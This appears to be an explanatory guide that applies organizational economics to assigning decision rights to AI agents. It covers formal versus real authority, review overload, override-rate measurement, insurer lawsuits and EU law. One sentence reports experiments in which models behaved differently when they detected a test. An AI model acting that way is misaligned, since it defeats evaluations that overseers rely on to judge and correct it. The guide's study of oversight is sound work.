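# Deciding Which Decisions AI Agents Should Hold: An Organizational Economics Guide

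## What decision rights are and what an AI agent changes

A decision right is the recognised power to choose an action for an organization and have it carried out. A purchasing manager who may sign orders up to $10,000 holds one, and so does a shop assistant who may take back a faulty kettle. Some decision rights come from ownership, since the owner of a machine may decide how to use it. But most people who make decisions at work own very little of what they decide about. Their rights come from a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law, as Aghion and Tirole (1997) point out in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

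The principal is the party on whose behalf someone decides, usually the firm or its owner. The delegate is the person or system given the decision to make. For most of the history of the firm the delegate was a person, but it may now be an AI agent, meaning software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as paying a supplier, ordering stock or editing a record, rather than only giving advice. Firms that use AI agents have to settle which decisions the software may make, which it may only propose, and which stay with people. Organizational economists, who study how firms divide work and authority internally, have worked on the same problem for human delegates for decades.

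### The four parts of a decision

Asking "who decides?" usually gets an unclear answer because several people take part in most decisions. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split the process into four steps: initiation (proposing ways to use the firm's resources), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring the decision makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly).

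For example, a customer writes that a $140 blender arrived with a cracked jug and asks for a refund. An AI agent reads the message, finds the order, examines the customer's photograph and proposes a full refund. A team leader approves it, and a payments clerk sends the money. At the end of the month, an internal auditor checks fifty refunds, including this one, against the evidence and the returns policy.

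A different party holds each part of this decision, and the firm can move one part without moving the others. If the AI agent sends the money once the team leader has approved, the clerk saves some time, but the same people decide who gets a refund. If the AI agent approves refunds and the clerk still sends the money, a person handles every payment, but a clerk who pays whatever is in the queue has no say over which customers get money. Moving approval is a much bigger change, even though it might look smaller on an organization chart.

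Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out decisions "decision management", and approving and monitoring them "decision control". They argue that in a small firm whose owner knows everything relevant, the owner can do all four, because the owner bears the losses from mistakes. Where the people who manage decisions do not bear a major share of the gains and losses, they hypothesize that the organizations that survive tend to assign management and control to different people. Fama and Jensen apply this hypothesis to large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits.

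An AI agent owns no shares and loses nothing when it refunds the wrong customer. If the 1983 argument carries over to software, an AI agent that proposes and carries out a decision should not, by default, also approve it and monitor the result. Separating these steps takes someone's time, though, and on a $140 refund that time can easily cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

### Three ideas from the economics of delegation

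A person can hold the official right to make a decision without having effective control over it. Aghion and Tirole call the official right formal authority and the effective control real authority. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But a boss who knows little about the case, and who believes that the subordinate wants roughly the same things, does better to rubber-stamp the proposal than to risk picking something worse. An overloaded boss rubber-stamps more. Suppose the team leader in the refund example receives 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The team leader has formal authority over all 400 but real authority over only the few they review properly. The AI agent has real authority over the rest, even though nobody at the firm decided to give it that authority.

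Economists call knowledge general if it is easy to pass on, such as a price or a stock count, and specific if it is hard to pass on. Jensen and Meckling, in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, argue that this difficulty leads firms to move decision rights towards the people who already have the knowledge, and that doing so raises efficiency as long as everyone's interests agree. Since interests do not fully agree, the firm also needs a control system. In the refund case, a warehouse packer may know that one batch of blenders went out in thin boxes but never have written it down. The AI agent can read every order the customer ever placed and still have no information about the boxes.

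Delegation also has costs. Jensen and Meckling introduced the concept of agency costs in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Fama and Jensen restate the definition as the costs of structuring, monitoring and bonding contracts between parties whose interests conflict, plus the value of whatever the firm loses because full enforcement would cost more than it brings in. Bonding means guarantees that the delegate provides. This report uses "delegation cost" to cover checking, safeguards and the errors that remain. People tend to forget the remaining errors. If a review costs $2 per refund and prevents $1.20 of losses on average, the firm is better off skipping the review and accepting some bad refunds.

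### Two meanings of "agent"

Economists call anyone who acts for a principal an agent. Aghion and Tirole's examples include a division manager under a chief executive and a student under a thesis advisor. In computing, an agent is software that takes actions towards a goal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that can plan and execute complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. An AI agent that issues refunds for a shop fits both meanings. To avoid confusion, this report uses "delegate" for the economic role and "AI agent" for the software.

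Hadfield and Koh see a real likeness between AI agents and human delegates, since developers build AI systems to optimize and economists model people as optimizers. But nobody can be sure what a given AI agent is optimizing. A designer cannot write down every outcome that matters, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency, and training leaves the system's goals opaque. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. It adds that a badly specified objective can still produce behaviour that the principal never wanted, and it cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. The firm's problem with a human delegate is mostly self-interest, whereas its problem with an AI agent is more often that the objective someone specified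 differs from the one they meant.

An AI agent's competence is also harder to judge. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) stresses that an agent may summarize records well and classify routine cases well enough, then mishandle a closely related exception in equally fluent prose. An agent's good work on one step of a process is therefore weak evidence that it will do the next step well.

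### Predicting and acting

Many AI systems in firms only predict. A fraud model, for example, scores card payments, and something else turns each score into a decision. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses this case to separate prediction, which is information about the state of the world, from judgment, which is working out what each action is worth in each state.

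An invented example shows why both matter. A model estimates a 5% chance that a $400 payment is fraudulent, so approving it carries an expected loss of $20. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank $15 in fees and goodwill, the expected loss from refusing is $14.25 (95% of $15), and the bank should refuse. If that cost is $30 instead, the expected loss from refusing rises to $28.50, and the bank should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud hasn't changed.

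Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that only people could supply the judgment. But an AI agent that approves or refuses payments has to weigh wrong approvals against wrong refusals somehow, even if nobody at the bank has told it what an annoyed customer costs. A firm that lets an agent act therefore also gives it some of the judgment, unless the firm has already set how much each mistake matters.

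The step from predicting to acting can be very small. Holmström describes a billing-support system that begins by drafting replies for staff to send. Then someone adds a one-click send button, gives the system write access to case fields, or lets it close "routine" tickets. Each change looks like a convenience. Holmström therefore distinguishes authority, which is what the organization allows the AI to do, from permissioning, which is the technical access that makes it possible. An AI agent with write access to the payments system can pay refunds even if the policy manual allows only the team leader to do so.

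### Four arrangements to choose among

For any one decision, a firm has four basic arrangements available.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | Who carries out | The refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | A person, perhaps with an AI prediction to hand | A person | A person or ordinary software | A team leader reads the complaint and settles it |
| The AI agent proposes and a person approves | The AI agent | A person, case by case | Either | The AI agent recommends $140; the team leader accepts or changes it |
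| The AI agent acts within a permitted range | The AI agent | The firm, in advance, for all cases inside the range | The AI agent | The AI agent pays claims up to $200 that come with a photograph and passes on the rest |
| The AI agent decides alone | The AI agent | The AI agent | The AI agent | The AI agent settles every claim, whatever its size |

The permitted range is the set of actions that the AI agent may take without asking. The firm approved these actions in advance when it set the $200 limit. A case outside the limit goes to someone with wider authority, which is called escalation. The table has no column for monitoring because, by Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the monitor in every row should be someone other than the party that acted.

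Holmström offers a similar scale with three tiers. In the advisory tier, a human sends what the AI drafts. In conditional automation, the AI may send a standard invoice message only if the ledger matches, the policy text is approved and no warning sign appears. In delegated execution, it may close a narrow class of cases without prior approval, but it still may not waive a charge. The last two tiers are both versions of the permitted range, and conditional automation is the tighter one. No tier lets an AI agent decide alone without limits.

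A firm makes this choice for each decision, and one AI agent may work under several arrangements while handling a single customer complaint. Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that are relevant to the choice, including how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, executing a trade and deleting a database are not.

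### How far firms let AI agents act in 2026

Many firms do not yet have to choose which decisions an AI agent should hold. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026. Finance is much further along. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April, 52% of the fintechs and traditional financial institutions surveyed worldwide were adopting agentic AI, with 29% in pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. These figures measure how many firms use AI, not how much authority they give it.

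The best official evidence on authority is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November that draws on the Financial Times, gives the main results. Some 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected AI agents to execute trades within a year. The answers were self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the 2% may be two or three firms. The Stack reported a 2% figure from the 2024 edition too, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, not a share of firms, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

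Survey results on autonomy depend heavily on wording. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms it surveyed, compared with the Bank's 2%. Both figures could be right, because an AI agent that answers invoice queries without asking anyone has some autonomy, but few bankers would say it has a high degree of autonomy.

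Surveys by companies with something to sell vary even more widely and deserve less weight. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reported in December that 41% of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed by the consultancy EY with Oxford Economics said their organizations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. In July, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that 90% of retail firms and 100% of wholesale firms restrict AI agents to looking things up. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 56% of firms with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live software without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. That 19-point drop in a month may be due more to a change in who answered than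 to any change in policy.

One commercial survey does ask about something close to the four arrangements. The research firm IDC, working for an AI vendor named Leah, found that 46% of organizations let AI agents take low-risk actions alone, 37% required approval before any action, and 9% allowed execution across workflows with audit controls. None had a fully autonomous agent in production, according to Retro Rabbit's *How much authority should your AI have?* (2026), which is a press release. The exact shares are unreliable, but they fit the Bank of England's pattern, in which firms that use AI agents mostly choose case-by-case approval or a permitted range, and very few let the software decide alone.

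To assign decision rights, a firm first lists its decisions and finds out who really makes them. It sets aside those the law reserves for a person, then works out who or what has the knowledge to make the rest and how much errors, checking and human time cost. It can then choose who has the final say, how wide a range the AI agent gets and who may overrule whom. Before handing anything over, the firm checks which of the economists' assumptions fail for software. It transfers authority in stages so that it can take it back.

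## List the decisions and find out who really makes them

A firm can list its decisions from the record of what it did last month, such as payments, orders, messages to customers, and edits to records. The organization chart is a worse source because it shows only formal authority. For each kind of action, someone asks who proposed it, who approved it, who could have stopped it, and whose information and preferences settled the outcome.

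The result is a register of decisions. Here is part of one for an invented refund desk where an AI agent proposes and a team leader approves.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can stop it | Who determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 | AI agent | Team leader | Payments clerk, until the money leaves | Probably the AI agent: the leader spends 40 seconds on each claim and changes 1 in 100 |
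| Refund above $200 | AI agent | Team leader | Payments clerk, until the money leaves | The team leader, who opens the photographs and changes 1 in 8 |
| Replacement or voucher instead of money | AI agent, which shows two offers | The customer | Warehouse, until dispatch | Partly whoever decided that only two offers appear |
| Which claims count as "routine" | The software vendor, through a default setting | Nobody | System administrator | The vendor |

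Refunds have two rows because the answer in the last column changes at $200. Any such change is a good reason to split a row. The last row is easy to miss because nobody at the firm remembers deciding it.

In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, Coney recommends such a register and reduces its purpose to showing whether a named person owned the decision and whether a record of it exists, which is what investors and regulators ask. But the recorded owner may have had almost no influence on the decision, which is why the register needs its last column.

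The "who can stop it" column needs to include the cost of reversing the decision as well as a name. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the delegate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action later at a cost. The principal then reverses only the mistakes that cost more than the reversal. If it takes $30 of staff time to recover a refund, wrong refunds of less than $30 will stand, even if the policy manual gives the team leader the right to cancel them.

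### The model behind the last column

Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model explains how the last column can differ from the approval column. In the model, a principal and a delegate must choose one of at least three projects or do nothing. At the refund desk, the team leader is the principal, and the projects are the ways to settle a complaint. At first, neither party can tell the projects apart. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and at least one project is so bad that anyone who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

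The principal's best project is worth B to the principal, and the delegate's favourite is worth b to the delegate. If the delegate's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, the delegate gets βb. The numbers α and β measure congruence, and when both equal 1, the two parties want the same thing.

Both parties can investigate. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The delegate does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and each extra point costs more than the one before. The payoffs depend on who holds formal authority:

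| Formal authority | Principal's payoff | Delegate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of E | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of e |
| Delegate | eαB + (1 − e)EB − cost of E | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − cost of e |

In the top row, the principal knows the payoffs with probability E and picks the best project, whatever the delegate proposed. With probability (1 − E)e, only the delegate knows the payoffs, and the principal approves the proposal because αB is better than nothing. In the remaining cases, neither knows the payoffs and nothing happens. So the delegate has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases, despite having no formal authority.

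Suppose a proper review of a refund takes six minutes. The team leader can do 80 in an eight-hour day, which is 20% of the day's 400 proposals. If the AI agent has the facts in 90% of cases, it really decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the proposals. If proposals grow to 4,000 a day, the team leader can properly review only 2%, and the AI agent's share rises to 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%.

These figures make the arrangement look better than it is, because a delegate in the model admits when it knows nothing. An AI agent that always proposes something will also settle the cases where it is guessing. This adds 8% of all cases to those the agent settles in the first example, and almost 10% in the second.

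The right to overrule is worth the principal's payoff in the top row minus the one in the bottom row. With both parties' efforts held fixed, the difference is Ee(1 − α)B, because the right matters only when both parties know the facts and disagree. If B is $100 and α is 0.8, the right is worth $3.60 per case to the team leader with 400 proposals and 36 cents to the one with 4,000.

All this assumes that a proposal the principal dislikes is better than nothing. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where one of the plausible projects would lose the principal money. Even a principal who knows nothing can then use formal authority, by refusing to approve a proposal until the delegate supplies evidence that it is not that project. A busy team leader can do the same by rejecting any proposal without the order record and the photograph.

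### Initiative against control

So far the efforts have been fixed, but a human delegate's effort depends on supervision. In the model, the delegate's gain from one more point of e is (1 − E)b. The more the principal knows, the more often the delegate's work goes unused, so the delegate puts in less effort.

Suppose a human buyer is looking for suppliers, and the buyer's costs make e equal to 1 − E. The best supplier saves the firm $100 and the buyer's favourite saves $80. If the head of purchasing knows the market in 50% of cases, the buyer's effort e is also 50%, and the firm expects to save $50 + (0.5 × 0.5 × $80) = $70. If the head of purchasing knows it in only 20% of cases, e rises to 80%, and the firm expects to save $20 + (0.8 × 0.8 × $80) = $71.20. The firm does slightly better with a less informed boss, even before counting the boss's time.

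This doesn't work for every decision. A head of purchasing who knew the answer in 90% of cases would save the firm $90.80 and should keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep the activities they know best from experience.

Letting the boss know less also doesn't work if the delegate's effort stays the same. If the buyer had kept investigating 50% of cases, the drop in the boss's knowledge would have cut the saving from $70 to $52. An AI agent is closer to this case, since expecting to be overruled doesn't normally make it search less. A firm that lets its reviewers know less about an AI agent's cases gives up control and gets little or no extra initiative in return.

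Handing over formal authority encourages a human delegate further, because the gain from one more point of e rises to (1 − βE)b. Suppose the buyer's favourite now saves the firm $95, but the boss's favourite gives the buyer only half the benefit of their own. If the boss keeps the decision and knows the market in half of cases, the firm expects $73.75. If the buyer gets the decision, the buyer investigates 75% of cases, and the firm expects $83.75. (In the full model the boss would then investigate less, which trims the gain.)

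### What raises a subordinate's real authority

Aghion and Tirole describe several factors that shift control to a subordinate while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. Each has a counterpart when a person approves an AI agent's proposals.

Overload comes first in their list. They show that the best number of subordinates always leaves the boss overloaded, meaning that one more subordinate would take up attention worth more than the subordinate brings in if everyone's effort stayed the same. The firm accepts this because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages initiative. That reason mostly disappears with an AI agent, so a reviewer's overload is just a loss of control. Overload also arrives faster, because an AI agent can send ten times as many proposals without the hiring a human team would need.

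When a decision is urgent, the cost of waiting can make it better to approve a proposal without reviewing it. Suppose an AI agent proposes a price for a flash sale with 30 minutes left, and the reviewer has a 10% chance per minute of working out the best price. Waiting one minute loses a minute of profit at the proposed price, which is α times the best possible profit. It also gives the reviewer a 10% chance of finding the best price and gaining the remaining 1 − α for about 30 minutes. Approving without looking is therefore better if α is at least 3(1 − α), or 0.75. With five minutes left, the threshold falls to one third. Even a reviewer who thinks the AI agent is mediocre should therefore approve its urgent proposals without looking. A firm that dislikes this result has to change the deadline or the default, because telling the reviewer to be careful won't change the calculation.

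Better performance measurement raises a human subordinate's real authority in two ways. Good incentives make the subordinate more likely to propose something, and they give the boss less reason to check. An AI agent has no bonus to earn, but the second effect still applies. The principal's gain per unit of E is (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.8 and B is $100, a sure answer is worth $60 to the reviewer when the delegate knows the facts half the time, but only $28 when it knows them 90% of the time. Reviewers therefore have less reason to check a good AI agent. Athey, Bryan and Gans have since built this effect into a version of the model that includes an AI.

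Adding approvers can weaken oversight. If three equal partners share the profit from a decision, each gets only a third of the benefit of checking it and hopes that another will do it. Aghion and Tirole find that total checking can fall or rise, depending on cost conditions. Requiring a second signature on an AI agent's proposals therefore doesn't guarantee a second check. If the approvers want different things, as marketing and finance might, each has more reason to check, but a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

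Finally, a boss may overrule people only on important matters, to build a reputation for leaving them alone. A team leader who lets the AI agent's small errors stand has given it the small decisions. That may well be sensible, but the register should show that the agent makes them.

### Evidence from human delegates

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 government procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. Monitors normally check these officers' purchases before the money goes out. The researchers shifted authority from the monitors to some officers and offered some officers performance pay.

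Autonomy alone cut the prices the officers paid by 9%, with no fall in quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where the monitor did not cause delays.

The study is usually read as showing that officers can be trusted with more than governments think. The finding about the monitors matters just as much for anyone drawing up a register, because some approvers added delay without adding savings. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, recommends giving officers more autonomy and rigorously auditing purchases afterward. It also warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers over time. That risk has no obvious counterpart for software, though outsiders may well look for ways to exploit an AI agent that nobody checks before it pays.

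People who hold authority can also keep decisions they would do better to delegate. In Fehr, Herz and Wilkening's *The Lure of Authority* (2012), a laboratory experiment built on the Aghion–Tirole set-up, one participant could keep the right to choose a project or give it to a subordinate, and both could then put effort into finding a good project. Participants often kept the right even when giving it away would have earned them more. Those in control put in too much effort, and many subordinates put in too little, even though working harder would have earned them more. In a lecture on the experiment, Fehr (2010) reported that the participants most averse to losses were the most likely to keep the right, and that a substantial minority of subordinates made no effort.

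Managers filling in a register may therefore claim decisions that they should hand over, so the firm should ask what their approval changes. The finding about effort suggests that some clerks may also stop investigating cases if an AI agent then settles them. But these results come from a game among people, and a manager may feel differently about losing a decision to software than to a colleague.

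### When a person signs and software decides

Aghion and Tirole suggested that court rulings could be evidence of who has real authority. Two American health insurers now face lawsuits over that question.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to Medical Economics, it flags tests and procedures that Cigna doesn't accept for a patient's diagnosis. ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors used it to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each (cited in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). At that speed, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, so E in the model was close to zero.

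Cigna disputes this account. It told Hilton that PxDx is a simple process for common, relatively low-cost treatments, that it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", and that the review happens only after the patient has received the care. Hilton reported earlier, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, that Cigna had also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

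Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The company argued that PxDx met this promise because doctors control it. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the allegations would make a case if they were true. But Drozd also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, and Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits with leave to amend.

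The case is still some way from a decision. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by 29 October and that Cigna answer by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

UnitedHealth's system, nH Predict, compares a patient who is still in a nursing facility with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter, a critic of the industry, adds that internal documents of UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day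 stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, the staff had formal authority over the length of stay but almost no room to change it.

The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those appeals ended in a reversal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and nobody has tested the other 9,980 denials, so the 90% that many people quote as the system's error rate may not hold for all denials.

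UnitedHealth says the lawsuit rests on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) leaves that question for later. In the surviving contract claims, the plaintiffs say that software made the decisions, although UnitedHealth's documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but people applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

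The documents that the court told UnitedHealth to hand over would make a good checklist for anyone investigating real authority. They cover the developers' goals for nH Predict, whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions, how the company trained, evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and what its internal AI review board examined. The court did not require the source code, which is less helpful for finding out who decides than knowing what happens to an employee who disagrees with the prediction.

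This case will also take a while. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about the premiums it charged (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Some laws separately address human review that exists in name only, but both of these cases depend largely on what the insurers promised their members.

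### Control through the choice of options

A person can study every proposal carefully and still have little control if someone else decided what to show them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses which payoffs to report from those it has learned. If an AI agent cuts a list of forty suppliers to three, it has already rejected thirty-seven, even if the purchasing manager can choose freely among the rest.

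Tony Bader, a technology executive, makes this point in the World Economic Forum essay *The autonomy paradox* (2026). Bader advises firms to record what the system ranked, filtered, summarized and set as the default, as well as who approved the result. Bader gives no data on how often this changes decisions, but the advice is easy to follow if the AI agent logs the options it discarded.

The AI vendor, outside the firm, makes some of the choices. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) distinguishes three levels of control over an AI system that advises managers. The vendor trains the model, the firm writes the prompts and workflows, and the user asks the questions. The firm can adjust the prompts, workflows and questions, but it cannot undo the vendor's training. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs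 can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions.

Park used 20 business scenarios, each with two options, to test how much context can change a model's recommendations. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama, which was tested both before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. That training made Llama much less able to switch its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and GPT and Claude were at least as rigid. In a separate ranking task, the training changed which stakeholders Llama favoured.

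Park also calculates how much a system's behaviour has to shift before it reverses a recommendation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the system recommends an option 90% of the time under neutral wording, the required shift is at least 0.51 units. At 99% it is 1.61, about three times as much. Invented scenarios cannot show how often this rigidity matters in a real purchasing department, and some rigidity is useful because an AI agent should not drop a safety rule under pressure. A firm can run a similar test by giving the AI agent the same case twice with different priorities. If the recommendation does not change, the vendor belongs in the last column of the register.

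### What to measure

The override rate, the share of proposals that the reviewer changes, is the easiest sign to collect but also the easiest to misread. A team leader who changes 4% of the AI agent's proposals may be checking all of them and agreeing with 96%. Or the leader may be properly checking only one in five, and would disagree with 20% of all the proposals if they were properly checked, which also produces a 4% override rate.

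A blind sample can separate the two. The firm takes 100 past cases, hides the AI agent's proposals, and gives reviewers as long as they need to decide. If they disagree with the AI agent in 20 of the 100 cases but override only 4% of its proposals in daily work, they are catching about a fifth of the proposals they would change, so E is roughly 20%. This estimate treats the reviewers' unhurried decisions as the right benchmark, and it doesn't show whether their overrides improve results.

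Coding agents need this kind of test because they so often ask for permission to run a command or change a file. If a programmer approves 196 of 200 requests in a day, the 98% approval rate could reflect good requests or a habit of clicking "approve". The firm can add 20 harmless requests that any attentive programmer would refuse. If the programmer refuses five, the permission step is stopping about a quarter of the requests it should. The count should leave out any type of command the programmer has told the agent never to ask about again, because those commands are now in the permitted range and no longer approved case by case.

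Time per case is harder to explain away. If a proper review takes six minutes and the typical one takes 40 seconds, the reviewer cannot have opened most of the files. A few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of instant ones, so the firm should look at the share of cases that got at least the minimum time. It should also record how many options the AI agent considered, how many it showed, which came first, and how often the reviewer picked something that was not on the list.

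Aghion and Tirole suggest some less obvious ways to tell who really decides, including questionnaires and checking whom the decisions benefit. They also warn that how often a boss overrules subordinates understates the boss's power if subordinates have stopped proposing what the boss would reject. The same can happen with an AI agent adjusted to fit past approvals. Its override rate falls even though the reviewer's preferences still shape the result.

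Another suggestion is to find out whom people try to influence. If suppliers stop inviting the purchasing manager to lunch and start rewriting their product listings to suit the AI agent, they think the agent now decides what to buy.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes combining decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured interviews into one score for the gap between documented and practised authority. Nobody has tested the score yet, and a single number would not show which decisions have a gap. The firm can instead record the measurements in each decision's row of the register and repeat them whenever the volume of proposals jumps or the vendor changes the model.

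## Set aside the decisions the law keeps with a person

Some decisions in the register need no economic analysis yet, because the firm has no right to delegate them. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, so no board there can give a seat to software. Under newer rules, regulators and courts increasingly ask whether the person named as the decision maker could really have decided otherwise, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole mean by real authority.

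These rules apply to particular decisions in particular places, so the same AI agent may be allowed to pay a refund but not to reject a job applicant. The rules can also loosen, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

### When a score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

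The ban has three exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a firm to avoid all this by having an employee sign. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

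The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders give it what the CJEU's press release calls "a determining role" in granting credit. Had they ruled otherwise, SCHUFA could have called its score mere preparation, and the applicant would have had no effective way to find out how SCHUFA calculated it. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the ruling also means that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, even if no one invokes it.

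The judges gave no percentage at which a score counts as the decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that they left the German court to establish how much the score mattered and whether an exception applied. Suppose a lender refuses 490 of the 500 applicants who score below 40. Like a low override rate, that figure doesn't show whether the loan officers studied the files. The lender needs evidence of what the officers read and whether they could approve someone with a low score. A blind sample of past cases would also help.

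Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 set a similar standard for human review under Article 22. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token gesture such as a signature alone doesn't count.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22, partly by letting firms use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the attempt to weaken the article. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing article applies until those talks produce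 a law.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead lets firms use AI for high-risk purposes if the system meets extra requirements. The uses it lists as high-risk include ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing their life or health insurance and deciding who gets essential public benefits. One of the requirements, in Article 14, is that people can oversee the system effectively.

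According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and watch for malfunctions. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

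The power to reverse an output gives the overseer formal authority, but real authority also requires being able to understand and interpret that output. A recruiter who can click "reject recommendation" but cannot tell why the system ranked one applicant above another has only formal authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so an AI agent could act within a permitted range while someone with the right skills watches and can stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

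A high-risk AI system stays high-risk when a human is involved, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if an HR manager approves the final hire. A system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

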